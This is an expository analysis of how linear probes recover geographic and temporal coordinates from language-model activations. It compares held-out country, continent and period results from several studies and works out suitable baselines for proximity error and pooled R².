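Measuring how much withholding a group lowers the score requires the score for the same items under a random split. A country's difficulty depends on its size, fame and position, so comparing withheld French places with random places from everywhere would confuse the effect of withholding France with the difficulty of France itself. Gurnee and Tegmark compared each withheld block with the test items from that block in their default split. Barenholtz ran random five-fold splits over all the items he had used in the holdouts.

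Neither comparison equalises the amount of training data. Holding out a random fifth removes 20% of the places from training, while holding out the Americas removes about 31%. A stricter version would divide the American places in half at random and score two probes on the same half. The first probe would train on the other half and the rest of the world, and the second on the rest of the world only. The researcher would remove places from the first probe's training set until the two sets were the same size.

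### Scores for withheld items

**Median absolute error** is the easiest score to understand, since it is measured in years, degrees or kilometres. Half of the predictions are at least this close, but the score doesn't show how far off the rest are. For places, distance along the Earth's surface is safer than separate errors in latitude and longitude. If a place is at 179° west and the probe puts it at 179° east, subtracting the longitudes gives an error of 358 degrees, although the two points are only 2 degrees apart.

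An entity's **proximity error** is the fraction of entities whose predictions lie closer to its true location than its own prediction does. Gurnee and Tegmark introduced it because the same distance can matter more in one region than in another. A 500 km error is much worse on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, where few other places lie within 500 km. The comparison should include places from the rest of the world, not just those in the withheld country. If it covered only that country, a probe that put every place there at a single point would get a proximity error of 0, because no prediction would be strictly closer than another.

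**Rank correlation** (Spearman's) compares the order of the predictions with the true order and ignores distances, so shifting, stretching or compressing the predicted timeline doesn't change it. In Gurnee and Tegmark's test of withheld entity types, for example, the entertainment dataset had a poor proximity error but a high rank correlation. They suspected that the predictions were off by a constant amount, since songs, films and books have different typical dates.

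**The angle to the true centroid** gives even more leeway. A centroid is the average position of a country's places. Gurnee and Tegmark used the angle between true and predicted centroids to judge whether a withheld country was in the right relative position, and their plots also mark the mean of the training data. If $m$ is that mean, $p$ the true centroid and $\hat p$ the predicted one, the angle $\theta$ between the two directions is given by

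$$\cos\theta=\frac{(\hat p-m)\cdot(p-m)}{\lVert\hat p-m\rVert\,\lVert p-m\rVert}$$

A random direction gives an average angle of 90°. But the angle ignores distance, so a prediction one kilometre from the mean in Australia's direction counts as a perfect placement of Australia. Coarse features can also produce a small angle. If the activations recorded only which quarter of the map a country is in, and the probe moved each withheld country towards the middle of its quarter, the average angle would be only 22.5° for countries spread evenly in all directions.

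**Within-group correlation** measures how well the probe orders places within a country, regardless of where it puts the country on the map. It is the correlation between predictions and targets after subtracting the country's mean from each. The score suits a withheld country because a probe that has never trained on French places cannot benefit from tags for French provinces. Only features that also occur elsewhere can produce a correlation above zero. Its weakness is that most countries span only a small part of the map, so there is little order to detect.

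**R²** needs more care than the others, because its value depends on which items go into the denominator. In the invented world with countries at 10, 20, 50 and 60 degrees, the variance within each country is 4. Suppose we withhold the country at 60 and compute R² on its places alone. If the probe puts them all at one latitude and misses the country's mean by $e$ degrees, then

$$R^2_{\text{block}}=1-\frac{e^2+4}{4}=-\frac{e^2}{4}$$

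The probe with the perfect linear coordinate scores 0. A miss of one degree gives −0.25. The compressed coordinate scores −16, even though its prediction of 52 is reasonable. Because of this problem, Barenholtz calls R² within a single held-out group uninformative. He pools the held-out predictions from all the groups and computes R² once, so that the denominator is the variance of the whole dataset.

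The table below gives the scores for the invented world when each country is held out in turn. The rank correlation compares the four countries' true and predicted latitudes. With only one axis, the angle shows only whether the prediction is on the correct side of the training mean.

| What the activations hold | Median absolute error | Proximity error | Rank correlation | Correct side of training mean | Pooled R² |
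|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership features | 26.7° | 0.25 | −1 | none (always at the mean) | −0.77 |
| Membership and "northern" features | 16° | 0.19 | 0.6 | 4 of 4 | 0.24 |
| Compressed coordinate | 6.2° | 0.03 | 0.8 | 4 of 4 | 0.89 |
| Linear coordinate | 2° | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 | 0.99 |

The linear coordinate ranks first or ties for first on every score, and most scores separate it clearly from membership features. But the "northern" feature, a single yes-or-no fact, gets a perfect direction score. For withheld groups, I would report at least the median error, which shows how far off the predictions are, and the rank correlation, which shows whether they are in the right order.

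The average error can depend on whether countries or places are weighted equally. Weighting countries equally makes a country with ten places count as much as one with thousands, while a few countries with many places dominate the average if places are weighted equally. When the two averages differ, the errors for individual countries are worth checking.

### Intervals for a few large blocks

Places in a withheld country tend to be wrong together. If a probe puts France 1,000 km too far east, it will probably put Lyon and Lille too far east as well, and the second error adds little new information. An interval that treats every place as independent will be too narrow. With $m$ places per country and a correlation of $\rho$ between the errors of places in the same country, the variance of the average error exceeds the independent case by a factor of

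$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

The world dataset has roughly 145 places per country on average. With that many places and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 73, and the correct interval is 8.5 times as wide as the naive one.

The remedy is to resample whole groups. For countries, this means drawing countries at random with replacement, keeping all the places in each country drawn, recomputing the score, and repeating the process many times. Barenholtz did this with countries and centuries when he compared representations on the random split. Even with 5,984 test places, one of his 95% intervals for a difference in R² ran from −0.09 to 0.05.

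He kept the fitted probes fixed while resampling, so the intervals leave out the variation that would come from training on different countries. No resampling scheme works well with only five continents, because there are just 126 distinct ways to draw five with replacement, and most leave at least one continent out. Printing all five results is more informative.

### What a probe with no map scores

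Membership features contain no information about where any withheld country lies. In the table, they still have a proximity error of 0.25 on their own, which looks substantially better than the 0.5 that Gurnee and Tegmark give for random performance.

When the country at 60 is withheld, the probe predicts 26.7 for all its places, which is the mean of the other three countries. The predictions for places in the country at 50 are closer to 60 than that, but those for the countries at 10 and 20 are not. The withheld places tie with one another because they share a prediction. One country in four is therefore closer, and the score is 0.25. The other three folds also score 0.25, because in each one only the country nearest to the withheld country has closer predictions.

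The figure of 0.5 is for a prediction taken at random from anywhere on the map. Always predicting the middle scores better, because the middle is never on the far side of the map from the target. If the probe located all the other places correctly, this strategy would score 0.375 for places spread evenly along a line and about 0.29 for places spread evenly over a disc. A proximity error somewhat below 0.5 is therefore not evidence of a map.

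Pooled R² misleads in the opposite direction. A score of 0 is supposed to mean that a predictor does no better than the mean. The membership-only probe predicts a mean but scores −0.77, because R² uses the mean of all the scored items, including those from the withheld country, which the probe was not trained on.

The size of the discrepancy follows from a short calculation. With $k$ equal groups, let $\bar y$ be the overall mean and $\bar y_c$ the mean of group $c$. When we withhold group $c$, the mean of the others is $(k\bar y-\bar y_c)/(k-1)$, so the probe misses the group's mean by

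$$\bar y_c-\frac{k\bar y-\bar y_c}{k-1}=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(\bar y_c-\bar y)$$

Each miss is $k/(k-1)$ times as large as it would be if the probe predicted the overall mean. Write $B$ for the variance between groups and $W$ for the variance within them, so that $\eta^2=B/(B+W)$. Then

$$R^2_{\text{pooled}}=1-\frac{\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^2B+W}{B+W}=-\eta^2\left[\left(\frac{k}{k-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

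For the four countries, this is $-0.991\times 0.778=-0.77$. If nearly all the variance lies between groups, the value is about −0.56 for five groups, −0.23 for ten and −0.02 for a hundred. So a pooled R² of −0.3 would be better than knowing nothing with five equal groups, and clearly worse with a hundred.

One could also change the denominator to compare each prediction with the training mean of its own fold. The membership-only probe then scores exactly 0, and the "northern" feature scores 0.57 instead of 0.24.

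Rank correlation also has an unexpected baseline. The membership-only probe scores −1 in the table, and it would do so with any number of equal-sized groups, because the higher the withheld group, the lower the mean of the rest. With a hundred groups, these shifts in the mean are tiny and a little noise in real activations would hide them, but with four or five groups they can be large enough to affect the score.

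The formula assumes equal groups, which real countries and continents are not. It is simpler, and more reliable, to run a membership-only probe through the same holdout. For each item, replace the activation with a row of zeros and a single 1 in the column for its country. Then use the same folds, the same method of choosing the penalty and the same scores. As in the invented world, the prediction for a withheld country is then just the intercept. (Without an intercept, the probe would put every withheld country at latitude 0 and longitude 0, in the Gulf of Guinea.)

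The group-mean oracle cannot serve as the baseline here because it has no training average for a held-out group. Held-out scores should instead be compared with the membership-only probe's score on the same items. In the invented world, a probe with a proximity error of 0.25 does no better than country tags, even though 0.25 is well below 0.5.

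## What happened when countries, continents and periods were withheld

Two studies have scored place and time probes on groups that the probes never trained on. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld small blocks, such as one country or one decade, and found that the probes got worse but stayed clearly better than random. Barenholtz withheld whole continents and long stretches of history, and found that no representation he tested generalised well. The results are closer than these findings suggest, because Gurnee and Tegmark compare their scores with a baseline that is too easy to beat, while the zero point of Barenholtz's R² is too hard to reach.

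### One country, state or decade at a time

Gurnee and Tegmark scored probes on the withheld blocks by proximity error, where lower is better. They averaged this error over blocks, once for probes trained on other items from the block and once for probes trained without the block. The table gives their results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, show how much of its advantage over a random score of 0.5 a probe loses when it trains without the block. For world places, the loss is (0.164 − 0.071)/(0.5 − 0.071), or 22%.

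| Dataset | Withheld block | Error, normal split | Error, block withheld | Lead lost, 70B | Lead lost, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 22% | 23% |
| United States places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 18% | 13% |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 72% | 84% |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 1% | 1% |
| Entertainment | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 4% | 3% |
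| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 6% | 2% |

Withholding periods hardly reduces the time probes' accuracy. If Llama-2 had only an unrelated tag for each century, the probe would score about 0.375, well above the actual average of 0.119. The test is fairly easy, though, because almost every withheld century falls between centuries the probe was trained on, and the probe can use whatever features people of the seventeenth century share with people of the sixteenth and eighteenth. Similarly, a headline from 2015 mentions many of the same politicians as headlines from 2014 and 2016.

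The effect of model size is another reason to treat time and space separately. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters lowers the error on headlines by 0.076 under the normal split and by 0.064 for withheld years, so most of the improvement carries over to withheld years. For places in the United States, the error falls by 0.023 under the normal split but only 0.004 for withheld states. One would expect this if the larger model were mostly better at recognising which state a place is in, since that doesn't help a probe that has no coordinates for the state.

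Llama-2 seems to have features for individual states. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) took the main directions for place and time at layer 16 of the 7-billion-parameter model and rotated them so that each responded to as few items as possible. Many of the 32 leading space features picked out particular states, and the time features separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The rotation is designed to find localised features, so the result shows that state features can be found in the activations, but not that the activations contain nothing else about place.

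Gurnee and Tegmark report no confidence intervals for these averages. The New York average comes from five boroughs and the entertainment average from seven decades, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 may mean very little.

### How good is 0.164?

For withheld countries, 0.5 is an easy baseline to beat, because always predicting the middle of the map scores about 0.29 for places spread evenly over a disc. Measured against 0.29, the world probe loses 42% of its lead over the baseline, compared with 22% when measured against 0.5. The United States probe loses 40% of its lead when measured against 0.29.

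An uninformed guess may well have an error below 0.29 on the world dataset. Judging from how many places lie on each continent, their average position is somewhere around Libya. Libya is far from Kenya in kilometres, but guessing it for Kenya would still give a fairly low proximity error, because few predictions other than those for African places can be closer to Kenya, and only about 7% of the places are in Africa. Gurnee and Tegmark averaged over countries, so Africa's fifty-odd countries count for far more in their result than its share of the places. Testing a membership-only probe on the same holdout would settle the question, but they did not report one. An error of 0.164 is probably better than an uninformed guess, but by much less than the gap to 0.5 suggests.

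Gurnee and Tegmark's plots are better evidence. For each withheld country and state, they plotted the predicted position, the true position and the mean of the training data. A probe with no information would have placed every country at that mean. The predictions instead move away from it, generally towards the country's true position, but end up in the wrong place. They describe the relative positions as correct and the absolute positions as wrong. They give no average angle, so readers have to judge the agreement by eye, and a coarse regional feature could also move a prediction in roughly the right direction. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence that the probes read features the model has learned.

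### New York

The New York probe loses most of its lead when it trains without a borough, and its remaining lead may not be real. The 0.29 baseline assumes that the other predictions are accurate, but here their R² is only 0.359. They should therefore have about 0.6 times the spread of the true locations ($\sqrt{0.359}\approx0.6$) and cluster around the middle of the city. More of them are then closer to the target than a guess at the middle is. If the true locations fill a disc and the predictions fill one with 0.6 times its radius, that guess scores about 0.37.

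Because there are only five boroughs, withholding one also moves the average of the other four noticeably away from it. This raises the know-nothing score above 0.37, so an observed error of 0.433 is hard to tell apart from the error that no knowledge would produce.

Results from the random split support the same conclusion. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors only on the spelling of the names, using counts of two-, three- and four-character sequences. For New York, these reached an R² of 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The published probe's R² is within that interval for the largest Llama-2 and below it, at 0.219, for the smallest. Garg suggests that the names contain borough names and numbers that recur across the city. A probe can learn a position for "Queens" when its training data includes places in Queens, but it loses that cue when the borough is withheld.

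Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York relative to the smaller ones, and suggested that big enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. The holdout gives little support to this in Llama-2. The error for withheld boroughs falls from 0.473 in the smallest model to 0.433 in the largest, but Garg's objection applies to this result too, because a larger model may just make better use of the words in a name.

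### Leaving out a type of entity

Gurnee and Tegmark also withheld one type of entity at a time. For example, they trained a probe on everything except natural landmarks, then tested it on natural landmarks. The normal errors differ from those above because they averaged over types instead of countries or decades, and never withheld the majority type in a dataset.

| Dataset | Error, normal split | Error, type withheld | Lead over 0.5 lost |
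|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.113 | 0.147 | 9% |
| United States places | 0.173 | 0.203 | 9% |
| New York City places | 0.266 | 0.322 | 24% |
| Historical figures | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0% |
| Entertainment | 0.159 | 0.271 | 33% |
| Headlines | 0.144 | 0.219 | 21% |

They conclude that the probes largely generalise across types, with entertainment as the main exception. For the largest model, that is a fair summary of the results for places and historical figures. Headlines look like a second exception. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the headline probes lose 30% of their lead, about as much as the entertainment probes (29%).

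The entertainment failure is milder than its score suggests. If release dates were spread evenly over the seventy years, an error of $e$ years would put roughly $2e/70$ of the other predictions closer to the target. The average error of 0.159 would then be about 5.6 years, and 0.271 about 9.5 years. Together with the high rank correlation, this fits the constant shift that Gurnee and Tegmark suspected. A probe trained on songs and films cannot learn how much to add or subtract for a book, so it may date every book several years too late. The model could have a single time ordering for all three types, with a separate tag added for each type.

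### Whole continents

Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. He compared Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B with GloVe and Word2Vec, static word embeddings that give each word the same vector in every context. He also tried static vectors for Wikipedia entities, which give each place its own vector instead of using the vectors for the words in its name. The R² scores below pool the predictions for all five continents.

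| Representation | Latitude, random split | Latitude, continent withheld | Longitude, random split | Longitude, continent withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 | −0.52 | 0.55 | −0.89 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | −0.40 | 0.60 | −0.94 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 | −0.31 | 0.79 | −0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.64 |

The fall is enormous, but a probe that knows nothing about the withheld continent also gets a negative score.

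How negative the score is depends on each continent's share of the places and its average position. If a continent contains a share $p$ of the places, the average position of the other places is $1/(1-p)$ times as far from the continent's average as the overall average is. This factor is 1.08 for Africa, which has 7% of the places, and 1.44 for the Americas, which have 31%. Barenholtz does not report the continents' average positions, but rough values from an atlas are 30°N 90°W for the Americas, 50°N 10°E for Europe, 5°N 20°E for Africa, 25°N 90°E for Asia and 30°S 145°E for Oceania.

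The last quantity needed is the share of variance that lies between continents, which follows from Barenholtz's results for the group-mean oracle. A predictor given each place's country leaves about 4% of the variance in latitude unexplained. Within continents, its predictions correlate with the truth at 0.92, so it leaves $1-0.92^2$, or 15%, of the variance there unexplained. That 15% is the same variance as the 4% of the total, so the variance within continents is about 26% of the total and the other 74% lies between continents. The same calculation gives 91% for longitude.

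With these inputs, a probe with no information about the missing continent would score about −0.36 on latitude and −0.67 on longitude. Moving the assumed centres by a few degrees changes these figures by only a few hundredths. Llama-2-7B's probe has a squared error about 10% lower than this baseline for latitude (−0.22 against −0.36) and 2% lower for longitude (−0.64 against −0.67). These improvements are small enough, especially for longitude, that it is fair to call the result a failure to generalise.

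The errors for individual continents show where the little success comes from. The table lists Llama-2-7B's median error for each continent next to the distance from that continent's assumed centre to the average position of the rest.

| Continent withheld | Latitude: centre to average of the rest | Latitude: median error | Longitude: centre to average of the rest | Longitude: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
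| Africa | 23° | 19.5° | 8° | 16.9° |
| Americas | 5° | 26.6° | 147° | 152.5° |
| Asia | 2° | 6.5° | 99° | 70.3° |
| Europe | 33° | 34.4° | 3° | 23.6° |
| Oceania | 63° | 54.4° | 149° | 147.8° |

The distance approximates the median error of an uninformative probe when it is large, but when it is small, most of that probe's error would come from the spread of places within the continent.

The probe places a typical American location at around 60° east, the longitude of the Aral Sea. The average of the other continents is about 57° east, so the probe's predictions seem to contain no information about how far west the Americas are. It does better on Asia, which it places about 30 degrees closer to its true longitude than guessing the average of the other continents would.

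For some continents, the probe also does worse than guessing the same coordinate for every place. Most of Europe lies within 23 degrees of longitude 13° east, the average of the other continents, so guessing that longitude for every European place would give a smaller median error than the probe's 23.6 degrees. Guessing 25° north for every place in the Americas would probably also be more accurate than the probe's latitudes.

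Extrapolation explains some of the failure, but not the failure on Europe's longitudes, which fall well inside the range covered by the other continents. The model's poor knowledge of some regions may add to the errors there. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, found that a Pythia model's errors under a random split were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. But their model located Europe well, so poor knowledge does not explain the median error of 34 degrees of latitude when Barenholtz withholds Europe.

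The static entity vectors had the best latitude score under the continent holdout, at −0.03, and scored −0.68 for longitude. They cover only 89% of the places, so the comparison with Llama-2 is not exact. But the vector for a place comes from the words and links around it in Wikipedia, without any network processing its name, so whatever generalises in latitude from one continent to another does not seem to require a language model.

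### Long periods of history

The results were quite different when Barenholtz withheld each of his five periods of death years. Llama-2-7B scored 0.19, down from 0.78 under a random split, and Pythia scored 0.11, down from 0.68. GloVe scored −0.11, Word2Vec −0.16 and the entity vectors −0.27.

With five equal blocks, a probe that always predicts the training mean scores −0.56 times the share of the variance that lies between blocks. If that share is 80%, this baseline scores −0.45. All five representations beat it, including the three with negative scores. Llama-2-7B's squared error is 44% lower than the baseline's, a much larger reduction than the 10% and 2% for places.

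The table below gives Barenholtz's median error for each period, in years. The second column estimates the error of a probe that always predicts the average of the other four blocks. These estimates assume that the earliest block averages about AD 700 and that deaths are spread evenly within the later blocks. An even spread is a reasonable assumption because the dataset takes at most 350 people from each decade. Changing the earliest block's average by a century would move the estimates for the later blocks by about 25 years.

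| Period withheld | Knowing nothing (estimate) | GloVe | Word2Vec | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 935 BC–1150 | 700–900 | 644 | 647 | 538 | 509 |
| 1151–1385 | 185 | 174 | 204 | 191 | 133 |
| 1386–1599 | 95 | 156 | 138 | 137 | 108 |
| 1600–1814 | 360 | 183 | 210 | 133 | 97 |
| 1815–2021 | 625 | 398 | 413 | 328 | 337 |

Llama-2-7B's errors are 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, against 101 under the random split, but 509 and 337 years for the two periods at the ends. Judged by raw error alone, the probe seems able to interpolate across a gap of two centuries but not to extrapolate.

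The results look different when compared with a baseline that always guesses the average date of the other periods. The probe's good result for 1386–1599 has no value as evidence, because that period lies close to the average and the baseline does slightly better. The result for 1600–1814 is impressive, since the probe misses by 97 years and the baseline by about 360. Even the probe's 337-year error on the latest period is only about half the baseline's.

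Even so, the probe does poorly on the latest period. It presumably dates someone who died in 1918 to around 1580, more than two centuries before the latest dates in its training data. The probe evidently places such people later than average, but not even at the end of the training range, so the problem is more than a failure to predict dates outside that range.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

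The two studies largely agree about time. Gurnee and Tegmark found almost no loss when they withheld single centuries, and Barenholtz found that Llama-2-7B dated people from a withheld middle period about as accurately as people in general. His overall score is much worse than theirs mainly because two of his five blocks are at the ends of the timeline, and the earliest covers 2,000 years. Only two of the thirty centuries in the dataset are at the ends, so they hardly affect Gurnee and Tegmark's average.

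Some of the disagreement about space comes from the scores used. In the invented world, the membership-only probe's predictions had a proximity error of 0.25, which sounds good, but a pooled R² of −0.77, which sounds terrible. R² squares the errors, so a few thousand American places predicted 150 degrees from their true locations can make it very low by themselves.

The size of the blocks probably matters more, because withholding a continent also removes the neighbours that could help a probe place a missing country. In both studies, predictions moved in the right direction when one country was withheld, but barely did so when a whole continent was. This is what one would expect if the probe's success on single countries came from features that neighbours share. A map whose scale or orientation varied from continent to continent would also produce this pattern. Neither study tried the obvious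 intermediate test of withholding a country along with its neighbours.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Barenholtz tested no model above 7 billion parameters and lists this as a limitation, since larger models might generalise better to new continents. But Gurnee and Tegmark's error for withheld countries was 0.170 at 7 billion parameters, 0.156 at 13 billion and 0.164 at 70 billion. These results don't suggest that a larger Llama-2 would have generalised to new continents, although nobody has tested this.

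### Newer and larger models

No one appears to have published results for held-out countries, continents or periods on a model newer than Llama-2 or larger than its 70-billion-parameter version. The other studies that probe for coordinates use random splits. Godey and colleagues probed about a dozen model families on the world dataset, from a 14-million-parameter Pythia model up to Llama-2, and tested on a random fifth of the places. jacob_drori did the same with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Chu and colleagues probed GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 and reported that fine-tuning on locations lowered the probes' errors, but they also split their probe data at random.

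A probe's failure on withheld continents in Llama-2-7B is a poor guide to the result of the same test on a 2026 model, which may arrange places and dates differently.

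## What partial success and failure show

A probe that has never trained on a country tends to place it in the right direction from the middle of the map, but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that Llama-2 represents the world in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert these into latitude and longitude. It cannot memorise the conversion for a country it never trained on, so it gets only the relative position right.

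This explanation needs a further assumption. If the model's layout were a flat map that only had to be rotated, stretched and shifted, the conversion would take six numbers. The other countries would easily determine all six, and the probe would place the withheld country correctly. So either the layout is bent, with a scale or orientation that varies from region to region, or the probe relied on country tags because they made the training labels easier to fit.

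A shared tag for western Europe could produce the same pattern without any layout, as the "northern" feature did in the invented world.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model uses a "discretized hierarchical mesh", which is something between a smooth map and a set of tags. The model would represent each place as a weighted combination of its nearest reference points, at several levels of detail. Suppose it represents a French town as 60% a French reference point and 40% reference points in neighbouring countries. A probe trained without France has no weight for the French point, so it places the town in the right direction from the middle of the map but much too close to the middle, only 40% of the way to the neighbours.

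### Larger blocks and finer order

Withholding larger blocks of places should help distinguish these accounts. With shared tags, accuracy should collapse once the block includes every place that has the tag, because the probe can no longer learn where "western Europe" is. With a mesh, accuracy should collapse in much the same way once a place's neighbours are withheld. With a gently bent layout, accuracy should fall more gradually, since the probe can learn which way is north even from distant countries. The near-total failure on withheld continents therefore counts against a gently bent layout, but not against a strongly curved one.

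The order among withheld countries is also informative if a single probe places them all. If France and Spain share all their remaining tags, a probe trained without either puts them at the same point. With a gently bent layout, the probe would still put Spain south of France, even if it put both far from their true positions. Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time, so a different probe placed each one. Barenholtz's continent probes suit this comparison better because each placed dozens of withheld countries.

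Tags shared by every place in a held-out country give no order within it. A mesh gives some order, because towns near the Spanish border would draw more on Spanish reference points than towns near the Belgian border would. A fine-grained layout should order the whole country. Features that cross borders, such as a warm climate or a coastal location, could also produce some order without a layout.

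The available evidence on order inside groups comes from random splits. For Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz found within-country correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and a within-century correlation of 0.12 for death years. He concludes that the probes mostly sort items into the right country or century. But even a probe that read a continuous timeline would have a low within-century correlation if its errors were large compared with a century. If the errors are as large within groups as between them, and the probe's predictions are well calibrated, the expected correlation is

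$$r_{\text{within}}=\sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(1-\eta^2)}{1-\eta^2R^2}}$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variance that lies between groups. For death years, an R² of 0.78 and an $\eta^2$ of 0.996 give 0.12, exactly what Barenholtz observed. The weak order within centuries is therefore no evidence against a timeline. For places, the formula gives 0.48 for latitude and 0.42 for longitude, well above the observed values. This suggests that country tags do some of the work for places.

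Country tags don't explain all of the probe's success. After Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, a newly trained probe reached within-country correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, whereas country tags alone would give 0. The same probe had an R² of only about 0.01. The two results are compatible because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, and $0.55^2\times 0.04$ is about 0.01.

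The activations therefore distinguish places in the same country, but they could be doing so with finer tags, such as one for each state or province. The split was random, so the probe trained on other places from the same states and provinces as the test places. Large countries also dominate this correlation because their places are the most spread out, and Llama-2 seems to have features for individual American states. The same correlation would be much more informative for a country that the probe had never trained on.

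Gurnee and Tegmark offer another argument that the model lays out places and dates in its own coordinates. They trained probes on only the largest principal components of the activations. As they added components, the rank correlation rose much faster than R². They infer that the leading components already hold the order of the places and dates, and that the probe needs the rest to convert this order into degrees and years.

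But some gap would appear in any case, because the R² of a least-squares fit is roughly the square of its correlation, so a correlation of 0.7 goes with an R² of only about 0.5. The leading components could also be regional tags, which would vary a good deal across a dataset of places.

### How word statistics can produce a bent layout

Karkada and colleagues give a reason to expect a layout, and their theory also implies that it will be curved. They start with a table that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

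$$M_{ij}\approx\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. Methods such as Word2Vec choose vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce this table. Each principal component of the vectors then corresponds to one of the table's eigenvectors, the independent patterns that add up to the table.

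The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two words depends only on the distance between them. March and May should be associated as strongly as August and October. Karkada and colleagues checked this in English Wikipedia and found that the association between two months, or between two years, falls off roughly exponentially as they get further apart:

$$C(x,x')=e^{-|x-x'|/\sigma}$$

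The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are waves. For months, which repeat, they are ordinary sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in a year. The first two have equal size, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. Historical years don't repeat, so their waves do not fit a whole number of cycles, and the first two trace an open curve. In both cases a wave of frequency $k$ has an amplitude of

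$$a=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

so the slowest waves are the largest and come first among the principal components.

A linear probe can rebuild a date from these waves because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. On a scale from −1 to 1, the standard series is

$$x=\frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x-\frac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x+\frac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x-\dots\right)$$

Each extra wave component improves the resolution, even though no component has to be a latitude or a date. Karkada and colleagues prove that, on a regular grid that wraps round at its edges, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt r$ for a map, where $r$ is the number of components.

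They tested this on word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training each probe on 60 randomly chosen years and scoring it on the other 60. Almost every test year had training years on both sides, so the test measured interpolation.

### What this layout predicts for a withheld period

The exponential form also determines how a probe will treat a withheld period at the end of the timeline. The predictions of a ridge probe are always an intercept $b$ plus a weighted sum of dot products with the training vectors. If the vectors keep all their waves, those dot products are the values of $C$, so

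$$f(x)=b+\sum_i\alpha_i\,e^{-|x-x_i|/\sigma}$$

Take a date $x$ that is later than the last training date $x_n$. It is further from every training date than $x_n$ is, always by the same amount, so every term in the sum shrinks by the same factor:

$$f(x)-b=e^{-(x-x_n)/\sigma}\,\bigl(f(x_n)-b\bigr)$$

Beyond the last training date, the predictions move back towards the intercept. The table below shows this for a timeline from 1000 to 2000, with $\sigma$ set to 500 years, a negligible penalty, and a probe trained on every year outside the withheld period.

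| Withheld period | True date | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 1600–1800 | 1650 | 1647 |
| 1600–1800 | 1700 | 1696 |
| 1600–1800 | 1750 | 1747 |
| 1800–2000 | 1850 | 1762 |
| 1800–2000 | 1900 | 1727 |
| 1800–2000 | 1950 | 1696 |

The probe interpolates across two centuries with an error of only a few years. Its predictions for the last two centuries are far too early and in reverse order, even though the vectors contain every date in its proper place along a curve. Barenholtz's probe similarly placed people from the latest period later than average, but well before the end of its training range. He also found much better results for 1600–1814 than tags without overlap would give.

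Using fewer components can improve extrapolation. For example, an unpenalised probe that uses only the three slowest waves and trains on one date per century, from 1050 to 1750, would predict 1860 for 1850 and 1893 for 1950. These predictions are closer together than the true dates but in the right order. The faster waves let the full probe fit its training dates in ways that do not carry over to later dates.

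The same formula may explain why withheld countries and withheld continents gave such different results. In their model of the United States, Karkada and colleagues used a $\sigma$ of 20 degrees, chosen by eye. With that value, a probe would place a country 5 degrees from the nearest training places at 78% of those places' displacement from the middle of the map, and a continent 60 degrees away at 5%. These figures are rough, because the formula is exact only in one dimension and $\sigma$ may differ for the whole world.

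The difference between tags and a layout also becomes a matter of degree. When $\sigma$ is much smaller than the distance between groups, the groups' vectors are nearly orthogonal and act as membership features. When $\sigma$ is larger, the vectors of neighbouring groups overlap and the probe can interpolate between them.

It is less certain that activations in a language model follow this theory closely. Karkada and colleagues derive it for word vectors and find similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. But the largest component of Gemma's activations for American states separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers left this component out of the comparison. Years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar activations.

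### Maps and statistics

Gurnee and Tegmark present superficial statistics and coherent representations as rival accounts of what a model has learned. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, accepted their results but argued that correlations are no substitute for a map. He pointed out that older methods had already recovered rough geography from text, because Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas.

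In Karkada and colleagues' theory, co-occurrence statistics produce an ordered layout that a linear probe can read. Marcus may be right that the geography comes from such statistics, but the model could still have a map, and finding one doesn't show that the model has learned more than statistics.

The layout does not depend on direct associations between the words it arranges. Karkada and colleagues set the association between every pair of months to chance level, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Other words supplied the missing information, because "ski" goes with winter months and "beach" with summer ones. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but number words were not. In the same way, a model could place two towns near each other even if no text mentioned them together.

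Marcus also objected that the published map puts dozens of cities in the Atlantic, where no competent person would put them. These errors are weaker evidence about Llama-2 than they seem, because a least-squares probe averages over the locations that an activation is consistent with. If the activation for "Richmond" is consistent with both Virginia and England, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is in the middle of the ocean.

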